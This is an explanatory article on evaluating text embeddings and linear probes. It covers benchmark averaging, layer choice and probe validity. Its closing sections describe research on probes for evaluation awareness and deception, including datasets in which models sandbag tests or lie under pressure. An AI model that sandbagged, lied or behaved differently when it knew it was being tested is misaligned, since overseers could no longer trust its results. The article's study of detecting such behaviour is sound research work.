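Only the classification readout learns from labels. K-means starts with k centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. V-measure is high when each cluster contains a single class and each class falls into a single cluster. In retrieval, nDCG@10 is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. If a query has only one relevant document, the score is 1 when that document comes first, 0.63 when second, 0.5 when third, and 0 when eleventh or lower. The two correlations are rank correlations, so they depend only on the order of the similarity scores.

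An embedding can contain the information a task needs and still get a low score because of the method used to read it out. Suppose one coordinate records a text's topic (1 for sport, −1 for politics) and another records its tone (3 for formal, −3 for informal), and both tones are equally common in each topic. Logistic regression can identify the topic perfectly. K-means with two clusters will separate formal from informal texts, because the difference in tone is larger, and its V-measure for topic will be 0. A large coordinate can also outweigh the others in cosine similarity.

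Something similar may explain a result for BERT, an early transformer. With mean pooling, BERT beat the older GloVe word vectors at classification (61.7 against 57.3) but did much worse at retrieval (10.6 against 21.6). A classifier can learn to ignore unhelpful coordinates, whereas cosine similarity uses all of them. Classification and retrieval tasks also differ in their texts and labels, so the readout may not be the whole explanation.

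Training data also affects which tasks a model does well. The ST5 and GTR models share an architecture and differ only in their fine-tuning data. The data for ST5 suits similarity tasks, while the data for GTR consists of search queries and passages. The largest ST5 scored higher than the largest GTR at classification (73.4 to 67.4) but lower at retrieval (42.2 to 48.5). Muennighoff and colleagues found no model that was best in all seven categories.

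*Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (November 2026) still uses this way of scoring, with the same seven categories and the same kinds of readout.

### The exchange rate in an average

An average over tasks determines how many points in one category make up for the loss of a point in another. The original MTEB average counts each of the 56 English datasets equally. Retrieval has 15 datasets, classification has 12 and summarisation has one, so a gain of one point in retrieval makes up for a loss of 15 points in summarisation or 1.25 points in classification.

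Averaging the seven category scores instead gives each category equal weight, which changes the ranking of the 31 models in the English results. ST5-XXL still comes first, but SGPT-5.8B-msmarco falls from third to eighth because it is the best model at retrieval, which now counts for less, and the second worst at summarisation, which now counts for much more.

Even when the categories have equal weights, they do not influence the ranking of models equally. Retrieval scores ranged from 7.9 to 50.3, while summarisation scores ranged only from 23.3 to 31.6, so retrieval will usually affect the ranking more.

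Similar datasets can also distort an average, because each one adds weight to its kind of task without adding much information. Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *MMTEB*, expanded the benchmark to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages, then looked for smaller sets that would serve the same purpose. They used linear regression to predict models' scores on each task from their scores on the others, removed the most predictable task, and repeated this. The resulting English benchmark has 41 tasks. They also left out two popular retrieval datasets that developers often use for fine-tuning, since high scores on those might reflect training on the test's subject matter.

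No set of weights suits every user. A company building a search engine, for example, does not benefit from a higher clustering score, so it should look at the retrieval scores and, if possible, test the leading models on its own documents.

### Embedding models and language models

*The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, August 2026) compared 26 embedding models with ten language models on 37 tasks in five categories. The language models answered the tasks in text. Each model's overall score is the mean of its five category scores. The best language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 77.6, and the best embedding model, Octen-8B, scored 77.2.

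| Category | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Octen-8B | Best embedding model in the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 85.2 | 90.1 | 90.8 (SFR-2) |
| Clustering | 66.6 | 65.1 | 66.7 (SFR-2) |
| Semantic similarity | 88.5 | 88.7 | 88.8 (Qwen3-E-4B) |
| Pair classification | 83.2 | 86.1 | 87.1 (KaLM-12B) |
| Retrieval | 64.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 (Octen-8B) |
| Overall | 77.6 | 77.2 | |

The two overall scores are statistically tied. When El Assadi and colleagues redrew the set of tasks at random 10,000 times, the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −2.4 to +3.1 points.

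The tie also depends on how much weight each category gets in the average. Retrieval makes up 20 percent here. If the other four categories share the remaining weight equally, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads whenever retrieval makes up more than about 16 percent. At 10 percent, Octen-8B would lead by 0.6 points. Someone who only needs a classifier would do best with SFR-2, which ranks ninth overall.

The differences within categories come partly from the readout. For classification, the embedding models used a nearest-neighbour readout with all the labelled training examples, while the language models received only instructions and the label names. Giving one language model five examples per task did not help. Some embedding models had also trained on data similar to the test data. The result can help someone choose between these two ways of classifying texts, but it does not show that the embedding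 models contain more information about the classes.

For retrieval, the setup favored the language models instead. They received the entire collection of 82 to 415 documents in the prompt, so they could compare the documents with each other and with the query, whereas an embedding model turns each document into a vector before it receives any query. Their 8.5-point lead is also uncertain, because it rests on six tasks and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.2 to 16.8. After correction for the five comparisons between categories, this lead is no longer significant, but the embedding models' lead in classification remains significant.

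A second experiment suggests that language models help mainly with queries that require reasoning. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of such queries, using a language model to reorder the top results of a strong embedding model raised the score from 22.3 to 35.1. On BEIR, where most queries are simpler, the embedding model alone scored 63.1, higher than the best combination with reordering, which scored 60.3.

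Running the whole benchmark once cost $154 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $0.11 with Octen-8B, so the embedding model is the obvious choice for most of these tasks. Language models have improved since the tests, so the retrieval gap may have changed.

### How stable the rankings are

In May 2026, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov tested how much leaderboard rankings depend on the choice of datasets and the method of combining scores (*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*). They used leaderboard results from December 2025 for nine task categories in English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish, and included only open models that had not been trained on the datasets.

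To vary the datasets, they grouped datasets whose model scores correlated above 0.9, then drew one at random from each group. For example, the nine English clustering datasets form four groups, one of which contains five datasets. That group gets five ninths of the weight in a plain average, but only a quarter when each group contributes one dataset.

They varied the method by using 15 ranking schemes, which combine five ways of ranking models with three ways of weighting datasets. Some schemes add up weighted scores, some measure how far a model is from an imaginary one with the best result on every dataset, and some compare the models in pairs.

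The correlation with the official leaderboard was 0.93 to 0.97 for classification, 0.50 to 0.92 for retrieval, and 0.45 to 0.72 for English clustering. The choice of datasets and scheme therefore made little difference for classification, and a small lead on the leaderboard means less for retrieval or clustering than for classification.

Only one model, NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, was consistently among the ten best in all five languages. Qwen3-Embedding-4B was in English, French and Spanish. The most consistent models were in the top ten in six or seven of the nine task categories. When Gjorgjevikj and colleagues counted only first places, no model qualified in more than two categories. Different models led in different categories. For example, bge-m3 led in bitext mining and bilingual-embedding-large led in retrieval.

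The same NVIDIA model came fifth overall in the comparison by El Assadi and colleagues and was not the best in any category. It is a reasonable default for someone who does not yet know how they will use the embeddings, but another model will often be better for a particular task.

Some of the stability is also less meaningful than it seems. German, Hindi and Spanish each have only one clustering dataset, so every scheme ranks the models by their scores on that dataset, and the schemes agree perfectly even if the dataset is unrepresentative.

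### The same tasks at every layer

Every layer of a language model can supply an embedding, but people usually use the last one. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) examined this habit by testing each layer's output on 32 English MTEB tasks. Their models included the transformers Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, as well as Mamba, which updates a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

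On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle of the model.

They suggest that the last layers become too specialised for the training objective, while the middle layers have discarded irrelevant detail and kept what is useful. Results from image models support the view that the objective matters. In four image transformers that do not predict an image piece by piece, accuracy rose until the last layer. In AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next token, accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

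*Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, gives averages for three models:

| Model | Last layer | Best layer | Tasks on which the last layer is not the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec 8B | 64.7 | 66.8 | 100% |
| Pythia 410M | 49.8 | 53.3 | 96.6% |
| Mamba 130M | 46.9 | 50.9 | 100% |

The last column is weaker evidence than it seems. Pythia 410M has 24 layers. If all of them were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, some other layer would still beat the last on about 23 of every 24 tasks, or 96 percent. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores also exaggerates the improvement. Each layer's average score over all 32 tasks is better evidence, because much of the chance variation cancels out. Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers beat the last on this average too.

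### A dip at mid-depth

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues found a different pattern in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (June 2026). They tested general-purpose Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and two dedicated embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM. In classification, pair classification, retrieval and semantic similarity, scores rose through the early layers, stalled or fell around the middle, and then recovered. They usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the very last one. Clustering scores mostly improved with depth, and reranking scores hardly changed.

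Their main interest was lexicality, the influence of a text's exact words on its vector. They tested this with sets of three sentences. In one set, the first two sentences use different words to describe a motorcycle parked inside a building, while the third repeats the first but changes "inside" to "outside".

Each test uses three sentences. The first two mean the same thing, but the first and third share the most words. A layer passes if its vectors for the first two sentences are closer to each other than either is to the vector for the third. With mean pooling, success often dipped in the middle layers and improved later, but no layer eliminated the failures. Even the dedicated embedding models had trouble when the sentences differed only in an attribute, such as a colour, or in a relation, such as "inside" and "outside".

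Rizwan and colleagues tested whether the middle layers fail this test because they retain the most information about exact words. They trained a linear probe at each layer to identify the token at each position. The probes did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle. The middle layers were therefore poor both at recording the words in a form that a linear probe could easily read and at placing sentences with the same meaning close together.

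This conflicts with Skean and colleagues' explanation for their mid-depth peak. They use a measure called prompt entropy, which is high when a text's token vectors spread evenly over many directions and low when a few directions dominate. In Pythia, entropy falls in the middle layers, and they attribute those layers' usefulness partly to this compression. Rizwan and colleagues also found low entropy around the middle, but their models did poorly there, and scores improved only after entropy had begun to rise. The dip in scores also appeared in a model with full attention whose entropy stayed roughly constant, so compression alone can't explain it.

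### Why the results differ

Both groups found that the last layer is often not the best. They disagree about whether the middle layers are particularly good or particularly bad, most likely because they tested different models. Two of the three models in the 2024 table are small, with 130 and 410 million parameters, while Rizwan and colleagues' models have between 3 and 12 billion. The largest model in the table, LLM2Vec 8B, gained the least from switching layers. It had also received extra training for embedding tasks, so its small gain could be due to its size or to that training.

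Pooling is a less convincing explanation. Rizwan and colleagues used mean pooling for the general-purpose models and last-token pooling for the embedding models. Skean and colleagues averaged token vectors for several of their label-free measures. If they did the same for the MTEB tasks, pooling cannot explain why the general-purpose models behaved differently in the two studies.

But pooling can affect the shape of the curve. In the three-sentence test, mean pooling often gave a dip at mid-depth, while last-token pooling gave a plateau or a slow rise over the same layers. In the MTEB results, the pooling rule coincided with the type of model, so their separate effects are unclear.

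The two studies' tasks overlap more than their models do. Skean and colleagues used no retrieval tasks, a category in which the other study found a dip. But 22 of their 32 tasks were in classification, pair classification or semantic similarity, where that study also found dips. At least ten datasets appear in both studies. Differences in tasks may therefore change the size of the effect but are unlikely to turn a peak into a dip.

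The readout probably isn't the main cause either. The dip also appears in classification, which uses a trained classifier, and it should have disappeared there if a few large coordinates were merely distorting cosine similarity in the middle layers.

Part of the disagreement may be about wording. A peak two thirds of the way through a model could count as either "intermediate" or "late", and Rizwan and colleagues describe the strongest layers as mid-to-late. Running both sets of models on the ten shared datasets, with the same pooling rule, would show how much real disagreement remains.

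### What "the best layer" can mean

The phrase can refer to the layer with the highest average over many tasks, or to a different layer for each task. Suppose three layers of a model have these scores:

| Layer | Classification | Retrieval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 | 30 | 55 |
| 16 | 76 | 40 | 58 |
| 24 (last) | 70 | 44 | 57 |

Layer 16 has the highest average but is not the best at either task. Using it for both improves on the last layer by one point. Using layer 8 for classification and layer 24 for retrieval gives an average of 62, five points above the last layer. A claim that "the best layer" is five points better than the last would be true only for someone who can choose a layer for each task.

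The layer with the highest average also depends on how the tasks are weighted. If retrieval counts three times as much as classification, the last layer scores highest, with 50.5 compared with 49 for layer 16. If classification counts four times as much as retrieval, layer 8 scores highest. A benchmark without retrieval tasks could therefore favour an earlier layer than one with them would.

Studies also differ in whether the researcher chose the layer before or after seeing the test scores. Choosing afterwards shows how well the best layer could have done. Someone building a real system has to choose using separate labelled examples, as *LUMOS* did with its development set, and will sometimes pick a slightly worse layer. The improvement measured on new test data after such a choice is what to expect in practice.

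There may also be no single best layer for a task. In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) choose a set of layers for each task using a sample of its labelled training data. They first fit a linear regression at every layer and pick one that predicts the labels well and whose vectors spread fairly evenly over many directions. For each remaining layer, they remove what the selected layer already accounts for, then test how well what is left predicts the remaining errors. They add the most useful layer and repeat until they have a fixed number of layers.

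The selected layers varied with the task and were often not adjacent. Across text and other kinds of data, the method outperformed standard alternatives such as using only the last layer, by a wider margin in deeper models. But combining several layers produces a longer vector, and Dubois and colleagues found that shorter vectors can work better when labels are scarce, so a single layer may still be the better choice with only a few labelled examples per class.

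## What the accuracy of a linear probe shows about a concept

A linear probe is a downstream task run on a model's activations. The labels might record whether a text is a lie, whether a review praises the service or whether the model is about to answer a question correctly. The procedure resembles the classification tasks in MTEB, where a high score suggests that an embedding is useful for sorting texts. But researchers often conclude from a high probe score that the model "encodes" a concept, and that claim rests on several assumptions that the probe does not test.

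### How to make a probe

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) use a typical procedure to try to predict, before a language model writes any of its answer, whether it will solve a maths or programming problem.

1. They gave the model each problem several times and labelled the problem by the outcome, for example whether the most common of five answers was correct.
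2. They recorded the activations at every layer for the last few tokens of the prompt, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's.
3. For each combination of layer and token, they fitted a logistic regression with eight different penalties on large weights.
4. They kept the combination that did best on a fifth of the training problems, which they had set aside for this purpose.
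5. They scored that one probe, once, on separate test problems.

With eight probes for each pair of layer and token, a model with 28 layers and five candidate tokens gives 28 × 5 × 8 = 1,120 probes to choose from. The final test therefore has to use problems that were not used to choose the probe, as is also the case when choosing a layer for an embedding.

Many studies use the difference of class means, which is simpler than logistic regression. If μ₁ is the average activation for texts with the concept and μ₀ the average for texts without it, the probe's direction is w = μ₁ − μ₀, and a new text with activation h scores w·h. This method needs few labels and no tuning, but it gives weight to every coordinate whose average differs between the classes, whatever the reason.

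A linear probe's accuracy on held-out texts can overstate how well it detects a concept. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained 20 copies of a language model to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", using five words and four copies for each. Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly from the activations, even when the conversation was about something else. But the same copies supplied both the training and test examples, so the probes may have recognised the copy instead of the word, as Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge. Testing the probes on copies that were absent from training would distinguish between these explanations.

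### The dataset defines the concept

The labelled examples used to train a probe define what it measures, whatever the researcher means by "deception". In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) study a common recipe for deception probes. Each training example instructs the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then presents a simple statement as the model's own words, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. The label records which instruction was given. The recipe drops the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe cannot use whether the statement is true.

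Such a probe measures the effect of an instruction on the activations. Natarajan and colleagues interpret this effect as the intent to deceive. They may be right, but the model neither wrote the statements nor chose to lie in any of the examples.

The labels may also be predictable from the text without the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a classifier that uses weighted word counts and one that uses only question length. With labels from one attempt per problem by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for word counts and 0.61 for length. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, the linear probe scored 0.68 and length alone scored 0.73, so the probe's score is no evidence that the activations contain anything more than question length.

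Getting from "the probe is accurate" to "the model encodes concept C" requires all of the following:

- The probe predicts the labels of new examples.
- The labels mark C.
- The probe gets the answer from the activations and has not simply learned the labelling itself.
- The probe's score depends on C, and not on something that tends to accompany C in the data.
- The direction belongs to C, and not to the wording of the training prompts.
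- The probe also works on other kinds of text that involve C.

Held-out accuracy directly tests only the first of these. Even if all six hold, they show only that a linear readout can recover C. Testing whether the model uses C requires a separate kind of experiment.

### Control tasks and selectivity

If the activations preserve the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any labelling of that input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's score might come from this. Its main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags. The control task gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise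 them word by word. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

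The three probes are equally good at real tagging, but the large network is also very good at memorising random tags, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes can memorise too, since their 71.2 percent accuracy on random tags is far above chance. Dropout, a popular way to restrain networks by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably help. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a network with one hidden layer scored 92.3 percent and the simplest probe scored 89.0 percent. But the network also scored 93.0 percent on the control task, so its extra accuracy may have come from the probe itself.

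Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, and that this helps with tagging because many words nearly always have the same tag.

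That explanation also exposes a weakness in the method, which is that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. The same type of probe scored 71.2 percent on random tags with one layer and about 65 percent with the other. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports the same problem with reading properties from a model through a prompt instead of a separate classifier. Prompting scored 74.48 percent on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper concludes that random labels do not guarantee that control accuracy comes from the probe alone.

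The random labels also have to be predictable using the shortcut that a researcher is worried about. Hewitt and Liang's control works because the same words appear in training and testing, so a probe can score well by memorising their labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes control tasks more loosely as giving random labels to inputs. If every input gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new inputs better than chance, and selectivity is the real probe's accuracy above chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a control of this kind on models trained on artificial sequence tasks. On one task, its control probes stayed within 0.002 of the 0.5 baseline, while the real probes were almost perfect. Such a control can catch errors in the experiment, but it doesn't measure how much a probe can memorise.

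*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) makes good use of control labels. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of written reasoning will help a model answer correctly when copied into another run. States from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the shuffled control, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they must be using something besides position.

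Description length can also separate real tags from random ones. It adds up a probe's losses as the probe sees more labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated the tagging experiment with a large network as the probe. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5 percent for real tags and 91.9 percent for random ones. Sending the real tags to someone who already had the activations took 85 kilobits (about 0.09 bits per word), while the random tags took 470 (about 0.49 bits per word). The real tags took fewer bits because they follow a pattern that the probe can learn quickly, while it has to learn the random tags one word at a time.

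Voita and Titov found that description length was stable across ten probe designs, so there was no need to search for a selective one. Which ELMo layer is better still depends on the purpose. The real tags took 85 kilobits with the first layer and 103 with the second, so the first is better for someone who wants tags that are easy to learn. The gap between real and random tags was wider with the second layer, which makes it better for someone who wants grammar to stand out from word identity.

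### Linear and nonlinear probes

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes, as does the argument that a probe should find information that is easy to use. But a linear probe may miss a property that the model stores in a form no weighted sum can recover, as in Whitney and colleagues' puzzle with the hidden subset of bits.

Lugoloobi and colleagues report what may be such a case. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a model that can reason briefly or at length before it answers. They compared how well a linear probe and a network with 256 hidden units predicted whether the majority of five answers would be correct.

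| Reasoning | Problems solved | Linear probe, AUROC | Network, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

They suggest that, with longer reasoning, the activations still contain the information about success, but in a less linear form. The network has a large advantage at the highest setting, but it did worse than the linear probe at the medium setting. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because each AUROC is an average over three test sets, one of which has only 30 problems. At the highest setting the model solved 28 of these, so the AUROC for that set depends on where the probe ranks the two failures. Moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change that set's AUROC by 0.5 and the average by 0.17, which is more than the network's advantage of 0.12.

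The network did far worse than the linear probe on a related task, predicting how often the model would succeed on a set of competition problems. The correlation with the true success rate at the highest setting was 0.40 for the linear probe and 0.11 for the network. The network may have overfitted, because the training set had only 640 problems.

Other recent comparisons give little reason to expect nonlinear probes to do better than linear ones. In *Refit the Probe*, a linear probe scored 0.560 on a property that one of the models seemed not to represent, and a neural network scored 0.525. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested deception probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. A probe that could also use products of pairs of coordinates had an average AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression. Both averages are worse than guessing, so the shape of the boundary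 was not the main problem.

It is reasonable to start with a linear probe and try a network if that fails. If the network does better, a suitable control task can show whether it is also better at memorising.

### Two equally accurate scores

A probe can be accurate and selective and still measure a mixture of the concept and something else. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple proof. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. Here T is the target concept and N is a nuisance attribute, a distinct property that may be correlated with the target. Compare a score equal to T with a score equal to T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.8:

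| Service | Food | T | T + 0.8N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.8 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.8 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. Reviews with good service score at least 1 on the mixed score, and reviews with bad service score at most α. But if the reviewer changes only their opinion of the food, the mixed score changes and the other does not.

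Ordinary training can easily produce the mixed score. Suppose the activations have one coordinate for service and one for food, each 0 or 1, and the two opinions agree in 90 percent of the training reviews. The average activation is (1, 0.9) for good service and (0, 0.1) for bad service. The difference of class means is (1, 0.8), which gives the score T + 0.8N. If the opinions agree only half the time, the difference is (1, 0) and the score no longer depends on food. Even with 90 percent agreement, unregularised logistic regression would eventually ignore food in this noise-free example, because the service coordinate alone separates the classes perfectly. If the activations are noisy, the food coordinate helps to predict the label, so logistic regression will use it too.

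Klein measured how often this happens in practice, using two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four combinations of target and nuisance. For each combination, Klein fitted 70 standard probes per training sample. These were fitted with three methods (difference of means, logistic regression and partial least squares) at seven depths, with activations averaged over the tokens. In the main condition, target and nuisance agreed in 90 percent of the training examples.

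The test used counterfactual edits, which change the nuisance and leave the target alone. For the restaurant reviews, people had already written versions with a different opinion of the food. For the other texts, a language model proposed the edits, such as swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography or replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". Klein kept only the edits that two language models both accepted. Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in the probe's score after such an edit, divided by the average score gap between the two target classes when target and nuisance are uncorrelated. A value of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target class. In the example above, the value is 0.8.

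The table gives the range of nuisance sensitivity among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe.

| Target | Nuisance | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service in restaurant reviews | Opinion of the food | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse in biographies | Gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
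| Negative product reviews | Negation, such as "not" | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Negative product reviews | First person, such as "I" | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

In the largest Qwen model, the output of a probe for service moved more than four fifths of the way to the opposite class when only the description of the food changed. The output of another probe, which predicted the labels equally well, moved just over half as far. Replacing neutral words with synonyms had little effect (a median shift of 0.01 to 0.06), so the probes were not reacting to just any change in the text.

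Accuracy did not help identify the probes that were less sensitive to the nuisance. Among competitive probes, the correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the settings. Checking that a probe responds to the target does not help either. All the near-best service probes responded strongly when the opinion of the service changed (0.84 to 1.19), regardless of how they responded to changes in the opinion of the food.

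In the product reviews, the sensitivity came from correlations in the probe's training data, even when they had no counterpart in ordinary language. In natural reviews, negation is more common in negative reviews (64 percent) than in positive ones (30 percent), while first-person wording is about equally common in both. Klein then selected training reviews so that each of these nuisance features agreed with the target 90 percent of the time. The probes became at least as dependent on first-person wording as on negation.

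Training on equal numbers of all four combinations of target and nuisance removes that correlation. This left almost no systematic sensitivity in the biographies and product reviews. With Qwen and the restaurant reviews, the range among near-best probes fell to between 0.02 and 0.28. Individual edits still moved the score by a median of 0.25, but some raised it and others lowered it, so the changes partly cancelled out. The activation directions for service and food have a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, which makes them hard to separate completely.

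The best AUROC for service also fell, from 0.966 to 0.924 with Qwen. But Klein tested each probe on data with the same correlation as its training data, so the higher score partly reflects information about food. A lower score on balanced data can therefore be better evidence about the concept.

Balancing needs enough examples of the rarer combinations. If the target and nuisance are correlated in a probe's training data, a researcher can still choose among probes using the examples where the two disagree, such as good service with bad food. With Qwen, this lowered the sensitivity of the selected service probe from 0.69 to 0.54 and reduced AUROC by 0.012. When Klein also allowed probes that first remove the estimated food direction from the activations, the sensitivity fell to 0.34 and the reduction in AUROC was 0.007.

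The sizes of these effects are uncertain, especially for the restaurant reviews. The judges accepted only 86 of the 210 food edits, and the ranges for this setting change depending on which edits are included. In the product reviews, some edits to negation may also have changed the strength of the opinion. The 90 percent correlation is close to the natural one for surgeons, nurses and gender, but it is artificial for first-person wording. Klein's checks also cover only the nuisances someone has thought of, so a service probe that ignores the food could still depend on the reviewer's general mood.

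### The wording of the prompts

When researchers build a probe from contrasting prompts, the direction they find may be specific to the wording they chose. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The standard method averages the activations for prompts that announce a test, subtracts the average for prompts that describe ordinary use, and scores how well the resulting direction separates a different set of texts.

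Noël wrote six announcements of a test, such as a trial monitored by an oversight team, and six descriptions of ordinary use, such as a private chat. Pairing each announcement with each description gives 36 wrappers. Every wrapper surrounded the same tasks, so any difference between the resulting directions must come from the wrapper. Across ten models, the average cosine was 0.9995 between two directions from the same wrapper but different tasks, and 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees, between two directions from different wrappers.

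The second average includes pairs of wrappers that share one of their two halves. Noël estimates that 27 percent of the variation in the directions is common to all wrappers, 40 percent is specific to the announcement of the test and 32 percent to the description of ordinary use. If so, directions from two wrappers with no half in common would have a cosine of about 0.27. That is still far higher than the cosine between two random directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so directions from different wrappers are related.

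The near-perfect agreement within a wrapper is partly a result of the design. The task text is identical in both conditions, so it largely cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other, and a single task recovers the direction at a cosine of 0.9925. Noël found a different pattern in an earlier set of contrasting prompts by Manek, in which the items vary in wording. One item from that set gave a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction, although two halves of the set agreed at 0.931. With prompts built this way, the choice of items matters much more, and a small sample would give an unreliable direction.

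Two probes with a low cosine between them may still behave alike, if they differ only along dimensions in which the test texts hardly vary. Here, though, the choice of wrapper changed the conclusions. Noël scored four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and correlated the score with the logarithm of model size. When the same announcement of a test was contrasted with an agent in the middle of a job, the correlation was +0.94. It was −0.02 when the contrast was a commercial service answering requests from an app, and −0.82 when it was a private chat. Over all 36 wrappers, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether evaluation awareness rises or falls with size, and both results lie within this range.

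Four models are very few for a correlation, so these trends could have been noise. To check, Noël divided the test texts into random halves and calculated each wrapper's trend on both. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, so each wrapper's trend is mostly reproducible for these four models, but it may well be different for others.

The texts labelled as tests are mostly artificial multiple-choice questions, while the others are real user requests, so a classifier that only counts words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" and "write". Noël also made directions with no consistent meaning by randomly reversing the contrast for each item in Manek's set. These directions reached 70 to 116 percent of the published scores, partly because the usual score takes the best result from any layer and ignores the direction's sign.

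Noël criticises the method but leaves open whether models represent the fact that they are being tested. The practical advice is to use many wrappers and report the score for each. Adding more test texts barely improves comparisons between models, because most of the variation comes from wrappers affecting each model differently.

### Probes on new kinds of deception

A probe that measures deception in general should work on lies unlike those in its training data. Earlier probes for truth often failed much simpler tests. Natarajan and colleagues cite a study by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes trained on true and false statements misclassified the negations of those statements.

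Natarajan and colleagues tested deception probes on ten datasets of responses by Gemma 2 9B. They trained all the probes on the same simple facts but used a different pair of honest and dishonest instructions for each. Some pairs targeted a particular kind of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or giving a convenient answer under pressure. The table compares the default pair with the best targeted pair for each of five datasets, and gives the averages for all ten.

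| Dataset | Default probe, AUROC | Best targeted probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Producing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie about known facts when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging) | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

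The single probe chosen for its average performance reached a mean of 0.721, which is better than the default but well below the 0.797 from choosing a probe for each dataset. The best probe therefore depended on the kind of deception. For example, probes for concealment did best on sandbagging, and probes for dishonesty under pressure did best on lies told under pressure.

The true gap is probably smaller than these averages suggest. Natarajan and colleagues picked the best targeted probes after seeing the test results, which inflated their scores. They picked the all-round probe using examples from only three of the ten datasets, so another probe might have had a higher average. They also chose the best targeted probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again in 45 percent of cases, compared with about 6 percent by chance. Much of the specialisation is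 therefore real, although the choice of the best probe remains very uncertain.

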